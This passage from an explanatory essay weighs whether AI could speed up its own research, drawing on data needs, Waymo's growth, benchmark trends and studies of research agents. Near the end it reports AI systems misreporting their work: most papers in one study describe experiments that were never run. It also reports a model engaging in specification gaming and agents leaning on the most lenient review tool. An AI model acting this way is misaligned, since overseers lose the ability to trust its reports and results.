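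The company could catch the problem by testing its models in real restaurants, which takes much less data than training them there but can still take a lot. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need nearly 400 trials of each manager to tell one who succeeds 60% of the time from one who succeeds 50% of the time. It could run that many trials in an afternoon if they were bug fixes, but with restaurants it would have to open almost 800 and perhaps wait a year to see which ones failed.

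Reed describes his other objection to simulation as more speculative. He traces it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and notes that Ludwig von Mises had made the point earlier. Millions of people show what they want through what they buy and refuse to buy. Reed argues that this information doesn't exist until they make those choices, so no dataset contains the public's reaction to a product that nobody has offered. Even a very intelligent simulator would have to make that reaction up. Reed admits that he isn't sure he understands the argument well.

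The argument is convincing for launching products, setting prices or running for office. It matters much less for designing a bridge or diagnosing pneumonia, where success doesn't depend on what millions of people prefer. The difficulty of predicting what others will do also limits people as much as AI. Reed gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium. He plans for weeks, but his plan becomes useless about five minutes into a twelve-hour game. A much stronger player couldn't foresee the opponents' moves either, but would still beat him. Similarly, an AI system could outperform human managers without knowing what customers will do, if it made better guesses or corrected its mistakes faster.

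### Do learning algorithms transfer better than skills?

In Forethought's article, Davidson accepts that a network trained to do AI research couldn't directly take over most other jobs, but he expects its learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into skill, to carry over, as AlphaZero's worked for both chess and Go. Researchers developed the Transformer architecture for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it to do string theory.

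These observations are good evidence that a learning algorithm can be general, but only the human example shows that one can also learn from little data. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours because it could play itself repeatedly in a perfect simulation of the game, and transformer networks still need very large datasets. So Davidson is predicting that AI will discover an algorithm that is both general and able to learn from little data, which no engineer has yet achieved. Humans prove that such an algorithm is possible, but not that AI researchers could find it within a year or so.

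Davidson expects some combination of four approaches to work:

- Training from scratch could become as efficient as human learning, though he is unsure about this one.
- Models could get better at learning from what they see while they work. He thinks this would require them to store ideas in a richer form than words.
- They could practise on artificial examples based on a small amount of real data.
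- AI researchers could search for an entirely new kind of learning system.

Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems like the one evolution had. Davidson answers that digital work is already extremely varied. A company could develop an algorithm on maths and code, then see how quickly it learned World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an awkward government IT system. If it learned all of these from little data, it would probably learn many other jobs too. The company could also check it on a few real-world tasks.

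This is a good test, but in most digital tasks the learner soon sees the effect of its actions and can try again as often as it needs to. An algorithm could do well on all of them and still be bad at learning from a one-time decision whose result arrives two years later.

### What would 1,000 recorded workers teach?

An efficient learner would still need some real data about each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months:

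$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 333 \text{ person-years}$$

That is about 67 times the experience one person gains in five years. If an AI system needed ten times as much experience as a person, the recordings would be more than enough. If it needed 1,000 times as much, they would cover only a fifteenth of that. The example is therefore persuasive only if AI has already become much better at learning from little data.

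Cost is probably not the main obstacle. At $50 an hour, paying 1,000 people full wages for four months would cost about $33 million. Doing this for 1,000 different jobs would cost about $33 billion, a third of the $100 billion of data collection that Andrew Ho, the former OpenAI researcher who sells datasets, expects labs to need. The extra cost of recording the workers could be much lower, because they would also be doing their normal jobs.

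Even 333 person-years would contain few examples of rare events. Waymo, the robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the areas where it operates. If 1,000 ordinary drivers each drove 12,000 miles a year, four months of recordings would cover 4 million miles and include, on average, fewer than one such crash. An AI system would have to use near misses, simulations or general knowledge to learn how to avoid these crashes. Most people also learn to drive without being in a serious crash.

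Outcomes that take a long time to appear are a bigger problem. The cameras would record a manager interviewing a candidate, but not how well the new employee performed a year later. They would also record how last year's recruits turned out, but not the interviews that led to hiring them. A company could use its old records to connect decisions with results, though these would leave out much of what the manager saw and heard.

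A recording also doesn't show why an expert made a choice, or what would have happened if the expert had chosen differently. Asking people to narrate their work would capture some of their tacit judgement. But apprentices also learn by trying things and being corrected, so an AI system would probably need a period of supervised work after watching the recordings. That would be the kind of deployment Reed has in mind, on a much smaller scale than he expects.

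Some roles are so specific that only one person does them. Davidson accepts that AI would learn these more slowly, by shadowing that person. Recordings could also go out of date, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley. If AI takes over part of a job, the rest may change, and the company may need new data to automate it.

### Would companies hand over their data?

Davidson worries more about whether organisations would allow the recording than about how long it would take. Many companies depend on private data to stay ahead of their competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

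He thinks an AI company could pay firms enough to persuade them to share their data. A system trained on many firms' data could create far more value than any one firm gets from keeping its data secret, so the AI company could offer each firm more than its expected future profits. It could perhaps pay in AI company shares. It could also train a separate system for each firm's exclusive use.

Exclusive deals would leave much less data to learn from. A firm with 50 people in a role would record about 17 person-years of work in four months. It would need almost seven years to record as much as Davidson's 1,000 volunteers would in four months. AI's ability to learn from little data would then matter even more. Davidson also acknowledges that firms may distrust the AI company, that employees may resist training their replacements, and that laws may restrict the use of customer data.

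He still expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will struggle to hold out. His guess that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion therefore depends on how companies behave as well as on what AI can do. It applies much less to public hospitals, schools and government agencies, which face weaker competition.

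Reed thinks organisations with valuable data have far more bargaining power than they realise. He suggests that if they won't share it, an AI company might enter their industries and collect its own, one industry at a time. That would solve the access problem but take longer than training on existing data.

### How could AI research accelerate alone?

Both sides could be partly right. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, by helping AI improve algorithms. Broad capabilities help it do useful work elsewhere in the economy.

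The model uses elasticities, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another. For example, $\varepsilon_{C_1,A}$ is the percentage by which narrow capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency, $A$, rises by 1%. With $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which efficiency improves, AI research accelerates without additional people or chips if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

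For AI research to accelerate, a 1% rise in efficiency has to raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%. The first term in this condition is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which may be negative because research gets harder. The second is the effect of more capable AI researchers. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI research could accelerate even if AI learned nothing new about other work.

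Broad capabilities accelerate only if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

The extra term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, measures whether further gains in algorithmic efficiency help other work as much as earlier gains did. It is zero if they do and negative if they help less, for instance because data about other fields has run short.

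Suppose the two terms in the first condition add up to 1.4. The table shows how fast AI research and broad capabilities would then be progressing after five doublings of efficiency, compared with their pace at the start. The values are invented.

| Extra term | Pace of AI research | Pace of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| −0.2 | 4 times as fast | twice as fast |
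| −0.4 | 4 times as fast | unchanged |
| −0.6 | 4 times as fast | half as fast |

Nobody has measured this term for broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess for AI capability in general is close to zero, because benchmark scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But benchmarks mostly consist of work that is easy to grade. Reed's claim is about the work they leave out, so this evidence can't refute it. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones.

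They also describe how other fields could catch up. An AI system trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data while in use. This is essentially what Davidson expects. Other fields could lag for much of the explosion and then suddenly start to improve, so an early lag wouldn't show that Davidson was wrong.

### Which fields give quick feedback?

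The border between narrow and broad capabilities isn't sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect mathematics and much of coding to benefit early, along with AI research, because results in these fields are easy to check. Other sciences vary greatly in how long it takes to find out whether an idea was right. The times in this table are rough illustrations.

| Field | One way to check an idea | Time | Checks in a row per year |
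|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Run a formal proof through a proof checker | 1 minute | about 500,000 |
| Biology | Test a compound on cells in a laboratory | 2 weeks | 26 |
| Social science | Follow children from a preschool programme to their adult earnings | 25 years | 0.04 |

In mathematics, a company can make more attempts at a proof simply by adding chips, and a proof checker rejects the failures using almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields progress slowly. But a proof checker can't measure how interesting a theorem is, so some work in mathematics is also hard to grade.

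In biology, a laboratory can test thousands of compounds at once, but more computing power won't make the cells grow faster. AI could still speed up the work by choosing better experiments, so that a project needs five rounds instead of twenty.

Research in other fields can also require physical work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* examines 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judges that abstract reasoning is enough for only six, just one of which is among the five most important. The essay concludes that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, the reverse of the order expected on the steep view. Some of its judgements are debatable. It counts planning a study as more than abstract reasoning, although AI might soon do much of that on a computer. Preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials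 clearly require hands, but human technicians could do both under an AI system's direction.

Some biological questions take decades to answer, however good the researcher is. The news site Transformer points out that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Human biologists would have to wait just as long. Slow feedback therefore limits the field's progress more than it limits how good AI can become relative to people.

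Social science is often slow, and its results are often confounded (several possible causes are mixed together). If children who went to a preschool earn more as adults, the cause may be the preschool or their parents. Assigning places at random solves this problem, but researchers still have to wait for the children to grow up. Many effects are also small. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people vary), a study needs about 1,600 people in each group. Studies that compare national policies can't reach that sample size because there aren't enough countries.

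AI could quickly become better than people at analysing existing social data, and perhaps find useful evidence in old records. Training it to predict what a new policy would do is much harder, because its predictions would have to be graded against past studies, some of which are wrong.

Most office jobs give feedback faster than this. An accountant finds out within weeks whether the books balance, and a support agent often learns within minutes whether a customer's problem is solved. Davidson's forecast for competitive industries could therefore be roughly right even if biology and social science advanced slowly for many years.

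### Do self-driving cars show that deployment sets the pace?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving, which took decades. According to Prospect magazine, he and his co-author Sayash Kapoor blame much of the delay on the many unusual situations on the road. They expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

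The early history of self-driving cars fits their argument. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to NBC News. Fifteen years later, in May 2024, it was providing 50,000 paid rides a week. Self-driving systems practised in simulation, as AlphaZero did, but they still had to drive on real roads, where safety limited how quickly they could learn.

Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week less than two years later, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Weekly rides doubled about every seven months. In February 2026, Waymo said it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year, but UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, from later that year, lists 15 markets and gives no ride figure newer than 500,000.

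Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. Waymo equates the total to over 300 human lifetimes of driving, whereas a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. The cars needed far more practice than a person does, but these figures overstate the gap, because the cars could already drive well when they covered most of those miles, and the teenager has spent years watching traffic and learning how people behave.

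Waymo's cars now seem to be safer than human drivers in the places where they operate. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. An independent study of earlier data found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers across four markets, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). According to Quartz, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

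This history is strong evidence that data-hungry algorithms need real-world practice. But no carmaker has had the efficient learner that Davidson predicts, so we can't infer from this history how quickly one would learn to drive. Driving also leaves unusually little room for error. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before its owner could be 95% confident that it was safer. A company that automates expense reports can accept some mistakes and correct them later.

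Waymo's expansion to new cities depends on regulation as well as learning. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, which suggests that much of what the system has learned carries over. Expansion is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo hopes to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028.

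Deployment can therefore determine how fast progress happens without making it gradual. For fifteen years, Waymo's cars had little commercial use. Once they were good enough to carry paying passengers, the number of rides grew tenfold in under two years, and the growing fleet collected data faster than before. AI could follow the same pattern in other jobs, probably with a shorter wait where mistakes do little harm.

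## Do measurements so far show a slowdown or a takeoff?

Measurements so far do little to distinguish the gradual view from the steep one, because both predict much the same data until AI systems approach parity with human researchers. On both views, AI does more of the research every year and improves fastest where a program can check the result, while people, for now, decide what to work on. Similarly, an observer in 2022 could have learned little from Waymo's ride numbers about the growth that came two years later.

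So far, progress has been steady or has sped up slightly while budgets have grown rapidly, which fits both the gradual and the steep view. Over longer periods, a slowdown before parity despite growing budgets would favour the gradual view, and a speed-up that budgets can't explain would favour the steep one. Research judgement should also catch up with coding if the steep view is right, and stay far behind it if the gradual view is right.

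### Has the pace changed?

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even when the newer one gets nearly full marks on the tests the older one took. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

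That difference adds up to about 3 points over the fifteen months to November 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, so 3 points is weak evidence of a takeoff. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate would mean about 140 points a year.

The start of such an acceleration would be much harder to see. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting acceleration tests for a single date when the trend changed, whereas real progress might speed up more continuously. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method for the index in November 2026 (*Our latest work*), so comparisons over time have to use scores from one version.

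METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling every few months, but in 2026 models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore can't show whether the newest models are on trend.

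The same progress also looks different on the two measures. The index has risen by roughly equal amounts each year, so its chart is close to a straight line, while the horizon, measured in hours, has doubled repeatedly, so its chart curves steeply upwards. We can't conclude from the index's straight line that progress is slow, or from the horizon's curve that AI is improving itself.

Scores from a single release are even less reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models work out unfamiliar environments. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with different software around it. Someone who saw only the higher score might have taken it as evidence of a takeoff. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced on another combined index, from the benchmarking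 company Artificial Analysis.

The clearest sign of a speed-up, which concerns only Anthropic, is the METR estimate that changed Eli Lifland's forecast in November 2026. It put the company's pace of progress at about twice its historical rate. Anthropic itself has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. If both findings are right, the doubling may be too recent to count as sustained. AI research assistance would be only one possible cause, since Anthropic's spending on compute has also grown unusually fast.

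### What does steady progress cost?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Suppose a company gains 14 index points in each of two years, while its annual compute spending rises from $10 billion to $40 billion. Each point costs about $0.7 billion in the first year and $2.9 billion in the second. The company gets a quarter as much progress per dollar in the second year, but a chart of its progress over time shows a straight line.

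If spending grew more slowly, the effect on progress would depend on how much of that progress comes from spending. If training compute grew as fast as total spending, the two doublings in fourfold growth would account for about 9 of the 14 points, leaving 5 for better algorithms and data. With twofold growth, the yearly gain would then fall to 9.5 points. This calculation probably overstates compute's contribution, because part of the spending goes to serving customers, and Epoch AI has observed that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

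A company can face diminishing returns to compute in benchmark scores while its returns in revenue increase. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, much faster than its compute spending, so each dollar of compute earned more even if it bought fewer index points. A few points may be worth a great deal if they turn an assistant that needs constant correction into one that can finish a job.

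### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% or less in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and a model could overestimate another model's independence.

A rising share of work led by AI agents can also mean either that agents are taking over people's work or that they are adding new work. Suppose staff used to complete 100 units of work a month, and agents now add 35 units of experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. The agents lead 35 of 135 units, or 26%, but people still do everything they did before. If the agents had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 units, their share would be the same, but people would have gained about a quarter of their time for other research.

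In September 2026, OpenAI made the broader claim that it had built an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's data showed agents contributing at every stage of research, but rarely to high-level planning.

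Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked that same month where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Newer figures show improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These may not be the tasks Naam had in mind. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Those changes could inflate the gain if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, or hide some of it if they have started handing over harder ones.

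The word "intern" fits these numbers better than "researcher". If a week-long project had five tasks that each took most of a day, an agent with a 35% chance of completing each one would finish all five without help about once in 200 attempts. If a person corrected each failure, the agent could still save a lot of time.

OpenAI's success rates also vary widely by the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
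|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The fourth matters most for the data question, because the steep view depends on AI taking over the work it measures. In the autumn of 2026, agents at one leading company failed at about 70% of these jobs without help. The last row is surprising, because a company can check fairly easily whether code for serving models runs correctly and fast. Easy checking evidently doesn't guarantee success when the software is large and complicated.

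Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. Infobae reports that by October, a researcher at OpenAI had agents doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that more activity doesn't prove that science is progressing faster.

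It may be too early for the effect to appear. METR (2026) points out that capability trends lag behind the research that causes them, since nobody can measure an improvement until it is in a model. The models OpenAI released in the autumn mostly reflect work from before October. If agents multiplied the company's research effort, its index scores should rise faster in 2027. If the scores stay on trend, much of the extra agent work probably had little value, or research became harder as fast as the workforce grew.

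OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each of the six is about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain. Both figures are self-reports rather than measurements, and the gap between them shows that such reports are weak evidence. OpenAI's figure may also be low because people hesitate to give up colleagues. Neither figure would show that AI has reached parity, which concerns AI working without people.

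People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers said the same about the first model. For the second, one credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights, and another said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. The shift between these two models, released a few months apart, is small, but it is in the area where the gradual view predicts the slowest change.

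### What happens when agents have to work alone?

Company figures mostly describe agents working alongside people. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is at Princeton, tested agents working alone. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent works on a question that human researchers have spent months answering, before they publish their results. So the agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the people best able to judge its work are available.

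The team gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days for each question, with a Linux computer, open web access, GPU credits and $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

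AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents did the engineering well and that their failures were mostly failures of judgement. The agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers without help. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick trials on poor or artificial data. They also gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

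The agents also stopped too soon. The two runs used $1,130 and $1,235, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. The agents had checked their drafts with automatic reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. One paper went through ten rounds of the agent's own reviews without being accepted. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, and it gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool.

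These results fit the claim that research judgement lags behind coding, but they don't show that a lack of training data is the reason. Developers might fairly easily teach agents to spend the whole budget and change course after bad reviews. A reader of the essay suggested that many of the failures came from the software that managed the agent's planning and reviews, which a developer could change without changing the model. The team's members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early beliefs and couldn't use the feedback.

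The study also covers only two cases, which is too few to show how often an agent would succeed. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the researchers, acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate could have influenced the work. They recruited collaborators with other views and want to include outright opponents next time. Even a sympathetic reviewer, though, would probably have rejected the papers, given their problems.

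Epoch AI's evidence supports the same conclusion. InnovationEval gave an early negative result in October 2026. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index. So an employer can't tell from the index's rise of 14 points a year when a model will be good enough to replace anyone.

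### Are agents becoming more original?

Agents do well at research when someone has already defined success. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (August 2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to improve an existing model through further training, and found that on every benchmark, agents completed the whole process and improved on the original model. In one case, an agent raised a model's score on primary-school maths from 10% to 65% within four hours. The researchers conclude that agents reliably carry out the plans they choose and that the main constraint lies elsewhere. The choice of plan seems the most likely constraint.

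This kind of work is already cheap. In *Athanor* (2026), agents ran post-training from start to finish on public data for about $12,000 in computing costs. The paper predicts that anyone with the computing power and an automatic way to score a behaviour will be able to have agents train a model for it. Research judgement can't yet be scored automatically.

When agents can choose their own methods, they mostly choose familiar ones. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four agents 25 scientific machine-learning tasks, with eight powerful chips and 12 hours for each run. The agents relied on a common set of engineering techniques and rarely used ideas specific to the problem. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long research tasks and found that agents behaved "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

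The largest test of AI agents' originality appeared in December. More than 40 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions followed 936 AI agents for 12 weeks as they chose their own hypotheses, ran experiments and published 936 studies, many of them on training language models. People set only the broad themes. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. Without more specific human direction, the agents concentrated on small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

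In blind comparisons, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour than the human ones. That result is somewhat doubtful, because the same researchers found that reviewers who saw only the text missed errors in the agents' code. The difference in novelty is easier to believe, since it is very large and agrees with the smaller tests. Human preprints are also a selected sample, because people usually write up the projects that worked, while each agent typically took one study through to publication.

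Some newer models do better. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes to an existing solution, such as cutting the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable, a later Anthropic model, introduced new ideas. The steep view predicts this kind of change, which happened within a short series of models. But speed is about the easiest thing in AI research to measure, and according to the title, Fable also engaged in specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

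As further evidence that AI's judgement is improving, Chan and colleagues mention that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. A system that can choose the better of two ideas could help a laboratory avoid wasted experiments, though someone still has to think of the ideas. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

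### Is the gap between fields widening?

If progress depends on checking answers quickly, AI should be improving faster in mathematics than in fields where quick checks aren't possible. Its progress in mathematics has been fast. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* describes how recently people mocked language models for their mathematical mistakes. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, an internal version of the model produced new results on a series of open problems, using tokens that would cost customers about $2,000 in total. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

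Models have improved less dramatically at ordinary office work on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for Sol. Astra can settle open mathematical questions but still fails more than a quarter of these tasks. The gain in speed may matter more to users than the seven-point gain in score.

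In the natural sciences, the gap appears within single projects. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave agents 26 long tasks in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics, in which they had to find a mechanism that explained a set of observations. The best agents came close to human scientists or beat them on predictive accuracy, which a program can measure. But scientists also want insights from a mechanism, such as how turbulence would affect a larger fusion reactor. The agents did much worse than people when measured against 306 such insights. The researchers think agents focus too much on predictive accuracy, as one would expect from systems trained on numerical scores.

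Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got even worse results, Inc. Russia reports. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and nine AI systems wrote a paper on each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. About 114 failed a scientific honesty check, most often because the system described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra had the most papers that passed this check, with 11, but it was also the judge. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

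These results show a large gap, but it is harder to establish that the gap is widening. Each test covers models from about one date, and scores on different tests rise at different rates even when the underlying improvement is equal. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark in its index, and some of the curves are much steeper than others. For example, a 10-point rise in the index might take scores from 20% to 80% on one test, but only from 41% to 59% on another whose curve is a quarter as steep. The field measured by the first test would seem to be improving faster, although the same general improvement caused both changes.

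A fair comparison between fields would need a measure such as the length of task a model can complete in each, taken at two dates. Within AI research, OpenAI's figures come closest, because they cover monitoring, coding and building environments on the same scale. If the rate for building environments rose from 29% as quickly as the rates for easier work rose earlier, the gap would mean that automation of this work was running later. If it stayed near 29% while the other rates approached 100%, people would still be responsible for the part of the process that produces new training data.
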